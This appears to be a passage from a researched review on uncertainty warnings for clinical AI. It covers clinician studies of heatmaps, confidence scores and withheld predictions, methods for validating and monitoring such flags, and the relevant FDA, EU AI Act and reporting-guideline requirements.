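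| Trust in the outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians made better decisions, for example by asking them to correct the outlines. They chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling outlines and ten with poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but they reported only averages across all the scans. The physicians also rated the outlines as better, which is a little worrying because the map did not change the outlines. Trust rose most among the junior doctors, by 0.9 points. Duan and colleagues call this a benefit, but it could equally be over-reliance.

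Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions is also a poor measure of how good those decisions are. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested it, and 40.0% of the time when the system was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the system than without it (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was right.

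Even studies designed to test the effect of showing an AI's certainty may not measure whether clinicians decide better. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, planned to show 420 physicians hypothetical cases in which the AI's certainty was randomly high or low. The main outcomes are the physicians' ratings of their confidence and of how much the AI helped, so the results won't show which physicians chose the right treatment.

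### Can clinicians recognize a biased model from a heatmap?

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of whether clinicians can detect a shortcut for themselves. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes, since a patient could have more than one. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct, so guessing would give about 50%.

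The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the model.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. These were the changes from the 73.0% baseline:

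| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

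To use such a heatmap as a warning, a clinician would have to realize that the bones were highlighted because the model was estimating age, and then decide how much to discount its score. Many participants would not have been looking for this. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know models could be systematically biased. Jabbour and her colleagues suggested that clinicians might need more training with explanations, or that images might be a poor way to explain what a model is doing.

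The result is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to identify a model's faults from pictures. It is weaker evidence about warnings that state the fault directly, such as "This score depends heavily on the patient's age", because the study did not test any. Each clinician also saw only three patients with biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

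More experience with a faulty model might not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians repeated evidence that an AI's labels were wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as "lowly sensitive", but the labels were unrelated to how well the treatment worked. The physician chose whether to treat each patient, then saw whether the patient recovered.

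In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the treatment worked equally well in both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, it did nothing.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients whom physicians treated | 56% | 37% |
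| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the wrong labels led physicians to withhold an effective treatment from almost half of one group of patients. How reliable the physicians thought the AI was did not predict whom they treated. In the second experiment, physicians believed that a useless treatment worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

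In the first experiment, the physicians left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little idea how many would have recovered anyway. In both experiments, their ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This suggests that many physicians did not compare treated patients with untreated ones.

Doctors in a real hospital would know much more about the disease and the patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an expert system may be sensible when a doctor has no other knowledge. They did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they had no group that got the same labels from a human. In their earlier study, members of the public behaved similarly even though the labels were not presented as coming from an AI, so the problem may be trust in labels generally. Still, a hospital should not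 assume that its doctors will discover a shortcut by watching what happens to their patients, so someone has to compare the outcomes and tell them.

### Showing how certain the model is

A certainty score requires less interpretation than a heatmap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) tested both with four radiologists and 200 suspicious breast lesions on mammograms, 99 of them malignant. The radiologists classified each lesion unaided, then could change their answer after seeing a heatmap and again after seeing the model's prediction and its certainty.

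Radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with all the aids. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 76.5% with the heatmap, so it may have helped slightly more than the reported accuracy suggests. When radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% otherwise.

The model alone was right about 73% of the time, so the radiologists did better with it than they or the model did alone. But Jungmann and colleagues introduced the prediction and the certainty together, so the gain could have come entirely from the prediction. The radiologists did say that certainty affected their decisions, and a score of 70% to 80% with a plausible heatmap was enough to make them reconsider. Such a threshold is safe only if the score is well calibrated, and this score was the network's ordinary output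 probability.

A larger study did separate the two, but without clinicians. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 American adults online to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time, with different information about its reliability. The last two columns below give approximate percentages for a typical participant, converted from the study's regression results.

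| What participants saw | Correct guesses | Followed a wrong prediction with low stated reliability | Followed a wrong prediction with high stated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 62% | 84% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 48% | 91% |

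(The first two groups with AI saw no reliability figure for individual predictions, so for them these columns refer to the same predictions without the figure.)

The model's overall accuracy was little use to participants because it was the same 80% for every prediction. Confidence scores helped them reject low-confidence errors but made them more likely to accept high-confidence ones. Behzad and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of each, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Most of the improvement came from participants accepting correct predictions more often. A confidence score could therefore raise average accuracy without helping anyone catch the errors caused by a shortcut, which are often made with high confidence.

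The gains were also small, and the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant in the simplest comparison. After every guess, participants learned whether they were right, which would help them judge the scores. Clinicians often wait weeks to find out whether they were right, or never do.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by members of the same team, uses this experiment to make recommendations for physicians. It says that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, confidence scores did at least as well overall, and participants who saw accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow a confident error than those who saw only the prediction. The idea is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested on physicians.

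### Withholding the prediction

A radiologist quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn’t know." Software can address that complaint by abstaining when it is uncertain. Simulations of abstention usually assume that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states.

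The patients again had acute respiratory failure, but the main results concern treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the model was wrong about at least one diagnosis. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the model's predictions. The others saw only the correct predictions, with "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong one.

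These are the results for the diagnoses on which predictions were withheld from one group and shown to the other:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues think clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention. For example, a doctor who sees "pneumonia: likely" and no prediction for heart failure may prescribe antibiotics and nothing else.

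The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The 55% may also be too low, since missing 42% of needed treatments and giving 41% of unneeded treatments implies an accuracy of 58% to 59%. The figures come from separate statistical models with wide margins of error. Jabbour and colleagues also found a selection problem in the survey after collecting the data, which is another reason to repeat the study.

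Experience with AI may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the difference may have other causes.

The test favored abstention in one respect, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They therefore caught every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. With a real uncertainty score, clinicians would still see some confident errors. Jabbour and colleagues also did not compare withholding a prediction with showing it beside a label such as "uncertain", which Kompa and colleagues preferred. A hospital that chooses to withhold predictions could also try a more explicit message: "The model has not assessed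 heart failure. Consider it separately." It is unknown whether that would reduce the missed treatments.

### Prediction sets and written warnings

A prediction set shows several diagnoses, so it might keep a doctor from settling on one too early. The closest clinical test is *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, which in 2021 gave 11 of 22 physicians an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each of 16 written cases. The list included the correct diagnosis in only eight of the cases. Unlike conformal sets, the lists were all the same length, so physicians could not use length to judge how uncertain the AI was.

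In a 2024 randomized trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage, but the tasks were not medical. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a set that contains both answers is much like a withheld prediction, so it could lead to the same missed treatments.

Words are less precise than percentages, and two doctors may take "likely" to mean quite different probabilities. But a written warning can include a reason and an instruction. "No lactate result: consider ordering one" helps a doctor decide what to do next, whereas "62% confident" does not. Written warnings are also the more sensible format for spurious correlations, because a percentage cannot show that a model is relying on one. However, none of these studies compared such a warning with a number.

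### Reliance on cases without a flag

Wrong advice from an AI can make clinicians less accurate, even when the AI helps them on average. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that physicians' and medical students' accuracy on images of eardrums rose from 64% to 75% when they saw an AI's supposed diagnoses. The AI was right about 18 of the 21 images. Participants had already found the other three harder, and the gap in accuracy between those three and the rest widened once they saw the AI's advice.

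In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice has to be right more than 70% of the time to raise accuracy on average.

A flag should reduce the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians may become less careful when they don't see one. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and clinicians who see no flags catch 50% of them. With flags, they catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others, because they assume that advice without a flag is safe.

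| Share of the model's errors that get a flag | Errors clinicians catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60 of 100 |
| 60% | 50 of 100 |
| 50% | 45 of 100 |
| 0% | 20 of 100 |

With these invented rates, the flags do more harm than good if they cover less than 60% of the errors. The last row represents the emergency patients without chest drains, none of whom an uncertainty score would flag.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians feel this kind of reassurance. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study, a trainee general practitioner in Germany described a "false sense of security" when a language model agreed with them. The best measurement still comes from the income experiment, in which a high confidence score made people follow more of the model's confident errors. Jabbour and colleagues' main results cover only the predictions they withheld from one group, so those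 results do not show whether clinicians accepted the remaining predictions less critically.

### How many flags are too many?

Flagging more cases catches more errors, but it also produces more false alarms. Duan and colleagues tested several uncertainty thresholds on 50 patients from two other hospitals. About 37% of the outlines were unreliable by their definition. For every 100 such scans, their results work out at roughly:

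| Uncertainty threshold | Scans flagged | Reliable outlines flagged | Unreliable outlines without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 54 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.52 | 44 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 37 | 8 | 9 |

They chose 0.52 and suggest that scans without a flag could go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. About one in ten of the outlines on those scans would be unreliable, which seems too many for planning an operation without a check. Physicians would still have to review 44 of every 100 scans, and 13 of those 44 would have a reliable outline.

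Clinicians who see many unnecessary alerts tend to start ignoring them, which is called alert fatigue. The best data come from older alerts in electronic records. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Many drug alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are missing dangers.

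There is much less evidence about AI warnings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes reports of clinicians dismissing alerts, and of their trust collapsing after they saw a model make errors, even when it was performing as well as expected. COMPOSER's nurses received so few alerts that we can infer little from their response about how clinicians would respond to a system that flags 44% of scans. It would be better to show most uncertainty beside the result without an alert, and to interrupt clinicians only when they can do something specific, such as repeat a scan or order a missing test.

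## How should a warning be validated before clinicians rely on it?

Developers and hospitals can evaluate an uncertainty warning much as they would a blood test, with model error as the condition being tested for. The warning's sensitivity is the share of the model's errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct predictions that it doesn't flag.

### What a flag tells a clinician

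Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and is wrong about 5% of them. Its flag appears on 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones:

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| No flag | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,250 flags, 300 (24%) mark errors, whereas the same number placed at random would mark about 63. The other 200 errors have no flag, so 2.3% of unflagged predictions are still wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for measuring muscle area but not for ruling out a stroke.

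These percentages depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the same model is wrong on 15% of scans at another hospital. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 51% of flags would mark errors, so clinicians would probably think the warning worked better. But 7.3% of unflagged predictions would be wrong, three times the earlier rate. Each hospital therefore needs to know its own error rate among unflagged predictions.

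Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an error. This is simple for a diagnosis, but an estimated 12% risk of cancer can be correct whether or not a particular woman has cancer. If evaluators count every referral of a woman with a benign tumour as an error, 88% of referrals at a correctly estimated 12% risk will be errors, and no warning could prevent them without better inputs. For risk estimates, it makes more sense to check whether calibration is worse among flagged patients than among unflagged ones.

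Finally, someone has to check the unflagged scans for errors. A hospital that reviewed only the 1,250 flagged scans would find 300 errors, miss the other 200, and wrongly conclude that the flag catches every error. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this verification bias. Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged scans would reveal about 20 errors, which implies about 200 among all of them. This estimate would be rough, because finding 20 errors in that sample is compatible with a sensitivity from about 49% to 71%.

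### How many cases are enough?

The number of errors needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 370 errors. If the model is wrong about 5% of cases, the evaluators need some 7,400 cases to find that many. Looser margins are much cheaper:

| Margin | Errors needed | Cases, if 5% are errors | Cases, if 2% are errors |
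|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 369 | 7,400 | 18,400 |
| 10 points | 92 | 1,800 | 4,600 |
| 15 points | 41 | 820 | 2,050 |

The warning is therefore harder to validate when the model is more accurate. Estimating sensitivity separately in four patient groups would take about four times as many cases. Specificity is rarely hard to estimate, because the same sample would include about 7,000 correct predictions, enough to estimate it to within 1 percentage point.

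Developers often don't do a sample-size calculation even when validating the model itself. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 commercial AI products that analyze images of the eye. Only 22% of the 131 studies behind them included such a calculation, and seven of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

### Tests on past cases

The first stage is to run the model and its warning on old cases with known outcomes, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The developer should set the warning's threshold beforehand and report the results for each hospital and patient group.

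A good AUC at a new hospital is weak evidence that the flag will work there. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. On outside patients its AUC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, was 0.304. A flag that relied on these probabilities would probably appear too rarely, because extreme probabilities look certain.

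In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, models that predict deaths in intensive care had the opposite problem. Their calibration slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53 on four databases, which means their probabilities were too close together. The same kind of flag would probably appear too often.

### Planted shortcuts

To test a shortcut warning, a developer needs some predictions that definitely depend on a shortcut, and the surest way to get them is to plant one:

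1. Add a small letter to the corner of most training X-rays that show the disease and few of the others, then train a model on them.
2. Train a second model on the same X-rays with the letter placed at random.
3. Run the first model on new X-rays with and without the letter. If removing it moves the estimate across the decision threshold, the prediction depended on the letter and should get a warning.
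4. Count how many of those predictions get a warning, and how many of the unaffected ones do.

The second model is a check for false alarms. It should not rely on the letter, so if the warning still appears whenever the letter is present, it is triggered by the letter itself rather than by the model's reliance on it. The people running the test should not know what the cue is, because heatmaps failed in Adebayo's experiments when the cue was unknown.

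Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A method that misses a printed letter is unlikely to find a subtle difference between scanners, but one that finds the letter may still miss a chest drain, which varies in shape and position and usually appears alongside real disease.

### When nobody knows whether the association is causal

Experiments on the model, such as editing its input, can test the warning "This score depends heavily on the patient's age." They can't test the warning "Stopping this drug may not lower the risk," because that is a claim about the patient, not the model.

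The best reference standard for the second kind of claim is a randomized trial of the predictor. Moayyedi and colleagues reported such a trial in 2019 for the earlier example of heartburn drugs and pneumonia. In it, 17,598 patients with heart or artery disease received either pantoprazole (an acid-suppressing drug) or a placebo. Pneumonia was about equally common in both groups, so a warning that the association may not be causal would have been right, at least for patients like these.

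A developer could collect 100 pairs of treatments and outcomes that trials have already tested, and count how often the warning appears where the trial found no effect and where it found one. The developer should leave out pairs whose trials were too small to rule out an effect. If a language model writes the warnings, the trials should also be newer than its training data, because otherwise the warnings may reflect memorized results.

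Many predictors have never been tested in a trial, and some, such as frailty, can't be. Target trial emulations are a weaker substitute, and expert panels are weaker still.

Developers can also test a warning without knowing what causes the associations it marks. If the warning is meant to mark associations that may vanish elsewhere, those associations should change more between hospitals than unmarked ones. A developer with data from ten hospitals can check whether they do. A positive result would validate the warning as a guide to using the model at other hospitals, but not as a guide to treatment, because hospitals can share the same confounding.

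### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them. This tests the model on data as they arrive, whereas past cases usually come from a cleaned research database. Because the clinicians don't see the predictions, they can't act on them in ways that make them self-fulfilling.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

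| Test data | Change to the model or images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Added age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Also saved the images as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys | Retrained on all the earlier data | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

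In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), but adjusting for age and kidney side barely helped. The team found its fix for the file format problem using the first trial's kidneys, so the second trial is better evidence that the fix worked.

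Sensitivity estimates for patient groups can mislead when they are based on few cases. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every group. For girls it was 100%, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The 100% sensitivity for infants with both kidneys swollen is based on a single obstructed kidney.

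Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, ran a silent trial of 12 models at Stanford for five weeks. When a clinician ordered a blood test, each model predicted whether a result would be abnormal. All 12 had an AUC 0.01 to 0.08 lower than on past data. The patients may have changed. Also, some information in the research database is not available when a clinician places the order, and some fields did not match between that database and the live system.

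Corbin and colleagues suggest making no prediction when too much of a patient's data is missing, because their models did better when more was available. That would be a simple uncertainty warning, and a silent trial is a good place to set the threshold for how much missing data is too much.

Both trials tested predictions, not warnings. To test a warning too, the hospital only has to record the flag beside each prediction and compare it with the outcome, but collecting enough errors may take a long time. The blood-count models at Stanford ran on data from almost 19,000 patients in five weeks, but the silent trial in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covered 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital in six months. At that rate, 7,400 cases would take three and a half years.

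The type of error also matters. In the second Toronto trial, the model wrongly classified about 290 kidneys as obstructed but missed only about two obstructions. Even if the team had recorded a flag, they would have learned almost nothing about whether it caught missed obstructions, the errors they most wanted to avoid.

Silent trials also help hospitals prepare for live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in the UK's National Health Service ran a chest X-ray system in a silent trial before radiologists could see its output, and used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how researchers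 report them.

### Reader studies that include confident errors

Reader studies, in which clinicians assess test cases with and without the warning, show how clinicians respond to it. The cases must include wrong predictions that the warning doesn't flag, because clinicians who have the warning may check unflagged predictions less carefully. These errors are rare, so researchers have to include more of them than clinicians would see in practice, then correct for this when they average the results.

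Suppose a study uses equal numbers of four kinds of case. The last column applies its results to the 10,000 scans above:

| Kind of case | Change in correct decisions when clinicians see flags | Scans of this kind | Extra correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, flag | +20 points | 300 | +60 |
| Model wrong, no flag | −10 points | 200 | −20 |
| Model right, flag | −6 points | 950 | −57 |
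| Model right, no flag | 0 | 8,550 | 0 |

The study's simple average shows a 1-point improvement. In practice, clinicians would make 17 more wrong decisions per 10,000 scans, because most flags appear on correct predictions and lead some clinicians to reject those predictions. The hospital might still want the flags if the 60 errors they prevent are more serious than the 77 they cause.

### Randomized and stepped trials

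To isolate the warning's effect, a trial should show every clinician the model's predictions and randomly assign some of them to see the warning too. The COMPOSER study could not isolate this effect. If a hospital wants every ward to have the warning eventually, it can introduce it ward by ward in random order. This stepped design compares wards that have the warning with those still waiting, while accounting for changes over time.

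Such trials need about 6,700 patients in each group to detect a fall in wrong decisions from 5% to 4% with the usual statistical power. They need more if the hospital randomizes whole wards, because patients on the same ward receive similar care.

One cheaper option is regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold at which a flag appears. If the flag appears only when an uncertainty score exceeds 0.40, patients who score 0.39 and 0.41 should be nearly alike apart from the flag, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to it. Corbin and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for models that show their output only above a threshold. However, it measures the effect only near the threshold, where the flag is least likely to matter.

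*AI as an intervention* suggests preparing for a trial with causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed a different rule. For a warning, the rule might be "order another scan whenever the score exceeds 0.40". The estimate depends on the same assumptions as other causal studies of hospital records, so it is better used to choose which rule to test than to replace the trial.

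### Monitoring and withdrawal

A warning that passed every earlier test can stop working when the hospital changes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models at one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after it began using them. Nobody changed the models in that time. Each cell gives the figure from the original validation, the first six months of use and the period after that:

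| Model | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Checking only the AUC is risky. After six months, the first two models' AUCs had hardly changed, but their probabilities were already too extreme. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first. However, the fourth model does not fit this pattern well, and a change in calibration slope is not directly comparable with a change in AUC. Clinicians also saw the models' output, and acting on it could have caused some of the drift.

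In one study, missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in patient demographics. This is useful because a hospital can measure missing data immediately, whereas the outpatient diagnoses took two to eight weeks to confirm. The study covers one organization and does not identify the models, and the association does not prove that the missing data caused the decline.

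The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger a response. For the flag in the first example, the triggers might be:

| What the hospital checks | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 predictions (125 expected) | Fewer than 94 or more than 156 | Look for changes in the input data |
| Errors in a monthly random sample of 200 predictions without a flag (4 or 5 expected) | 12 or more | Stop treating "no flag" as reassurance, and investigate |
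| Calibration slope each quarter | Below 0.8 or above 1.2 | Recalibrate, then retest the flag's threshold |

The first two triggers would go off by chance less than 1% of the time. If the error rate among unflagged predictions rose from 2.3% to 7%, one month's sample would trigger a response about three times in four. The flag rate alone is not enough, because it can stay constant while the model fails, as with the emergency patients who had no chest drain.

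*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends a similar quarterly check for the intensive care models with compressed probabilities. If calibration drifts too far, the hospital would refit Platt scaling on its own recent patients. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, which concerns diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with a simple correction of this kind and retraining the model only if necessary.

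Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* proposes that developers make explicit promises to hospitals, including that uncertainty will rise on unfamiliar data. It gives a statistically significant increase in calibration error as an example of a broken promise. Statistical significance alone is a poor trigger, because a hospital with a million predictions a year would detect changes too small to matter, while a small clinic might miss a serious one. A limit on the size of the change, like those in the table, avoids this problem.

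There is little evidence on which monitoring schemes work. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development, and few followed models in live use. In these studies, monitoring led to action more readily when someone was responsible for responding to problems. A hospital therefore needs to name the person who can switch the warning off, and decide whether the model can stay on without it.

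### What regulators and guidelines ask for

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. In 2022, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised developers seeking the exemption to tell clinicians about problems such as missing data. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, mainly to let more software avoid regulation. For AI that counts as a device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers report performance by patient group and plan how to monitor it after sale. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form.

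From January 2025, a separate US rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use and the results of tests for validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement.

In the EU, the AI Act treats most AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk. Three of its articles are especially relevant:

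- Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

None of these articles explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each patient or a warning about spurious correlations. They also don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

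Guidelines for researchers are more specific about calibration. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting prediction models, includes calibration alongside discrimination. PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging such studies, also covers whether the inputs would be available when someone used the model, which could expose a model that depends on tests ordered after the diagnosis. STARD-AI (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes where the data came from and how the researchers assessed bias. DECIDE-AI (2022), for small early trials in live care, covers errors and how clinicians used the system.

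FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for healthcare AI, goes furthest on uncertainty. Kladny and colleagues note that it explicitly calls for calibrated uncertainty outputs. But a developer could provide these without showing that the warning catches errors or improves decisions.

Published research falls far short of these standards. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. Of the machine-learning articles, 3.7% mentioned external validation and 0.3% mentioned uncertainty quantification or a similar phrase. The true shares are probably higher, because the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, and would have missed an article that described its method as "conformal prediction". Siguachi and Williams (2026) reviewed 390 studies of clinical models from 2020 and 2021, and only 9% mentioned plans to update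 the model.

Navarro-Ballester (2026) writes in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* that products on the market often express uncertainty only through a simple confidence score. This is a radiologist's opinion, not a survey finding, but it fits the regulations, which give companies little reason to do more.

### The case for lighter requirements

Strict validation requirements could result in fewer warnings. If a company must run a large trial before it can show an uncertainty estimate, but can show the prediction without the estimate, it will probably leave the estimate out. Clinicians would then see the same errors with no warning.

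Small hospitals would also struggle to validate warnings themselves. The cloud computing for Stanford's silent trial cost less than $300, but running the trial required data scientists, engineers and specialists in the hospital's record system. Many hospitals have no such team, and some will never collect 370 errors from one model. Requiring every hospital to validate every warning for itself could limit these tools to large academic centres.

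The evidence a warning needs depends on how it will be used. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for detecting antibiotic resistance, argues that a model without reported calibration should not guide decisions that depend on the exact probability, but can still rank patients for review or operate at a fixed threshold that someone has tested on outside data. By the same reasoning, a flag that only moves a scan up a radiologist's list doesn't need to be based on a calibrated probability.

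For these reasons, the evidence required should depend on what happens when there is no flag. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, retrospective tests and a short silent trial are probably enough, provided the hospital keeps checking a sample of unflagged predictions. Hospitals can share the work of validation by pooling their errors, as long as they also report each site's results. If unflagged scans go straight to surgical planning, or nobody reads them, the people responsible should know the error rate among those scans precisely and have evidence from a trial that patients do at least as well.
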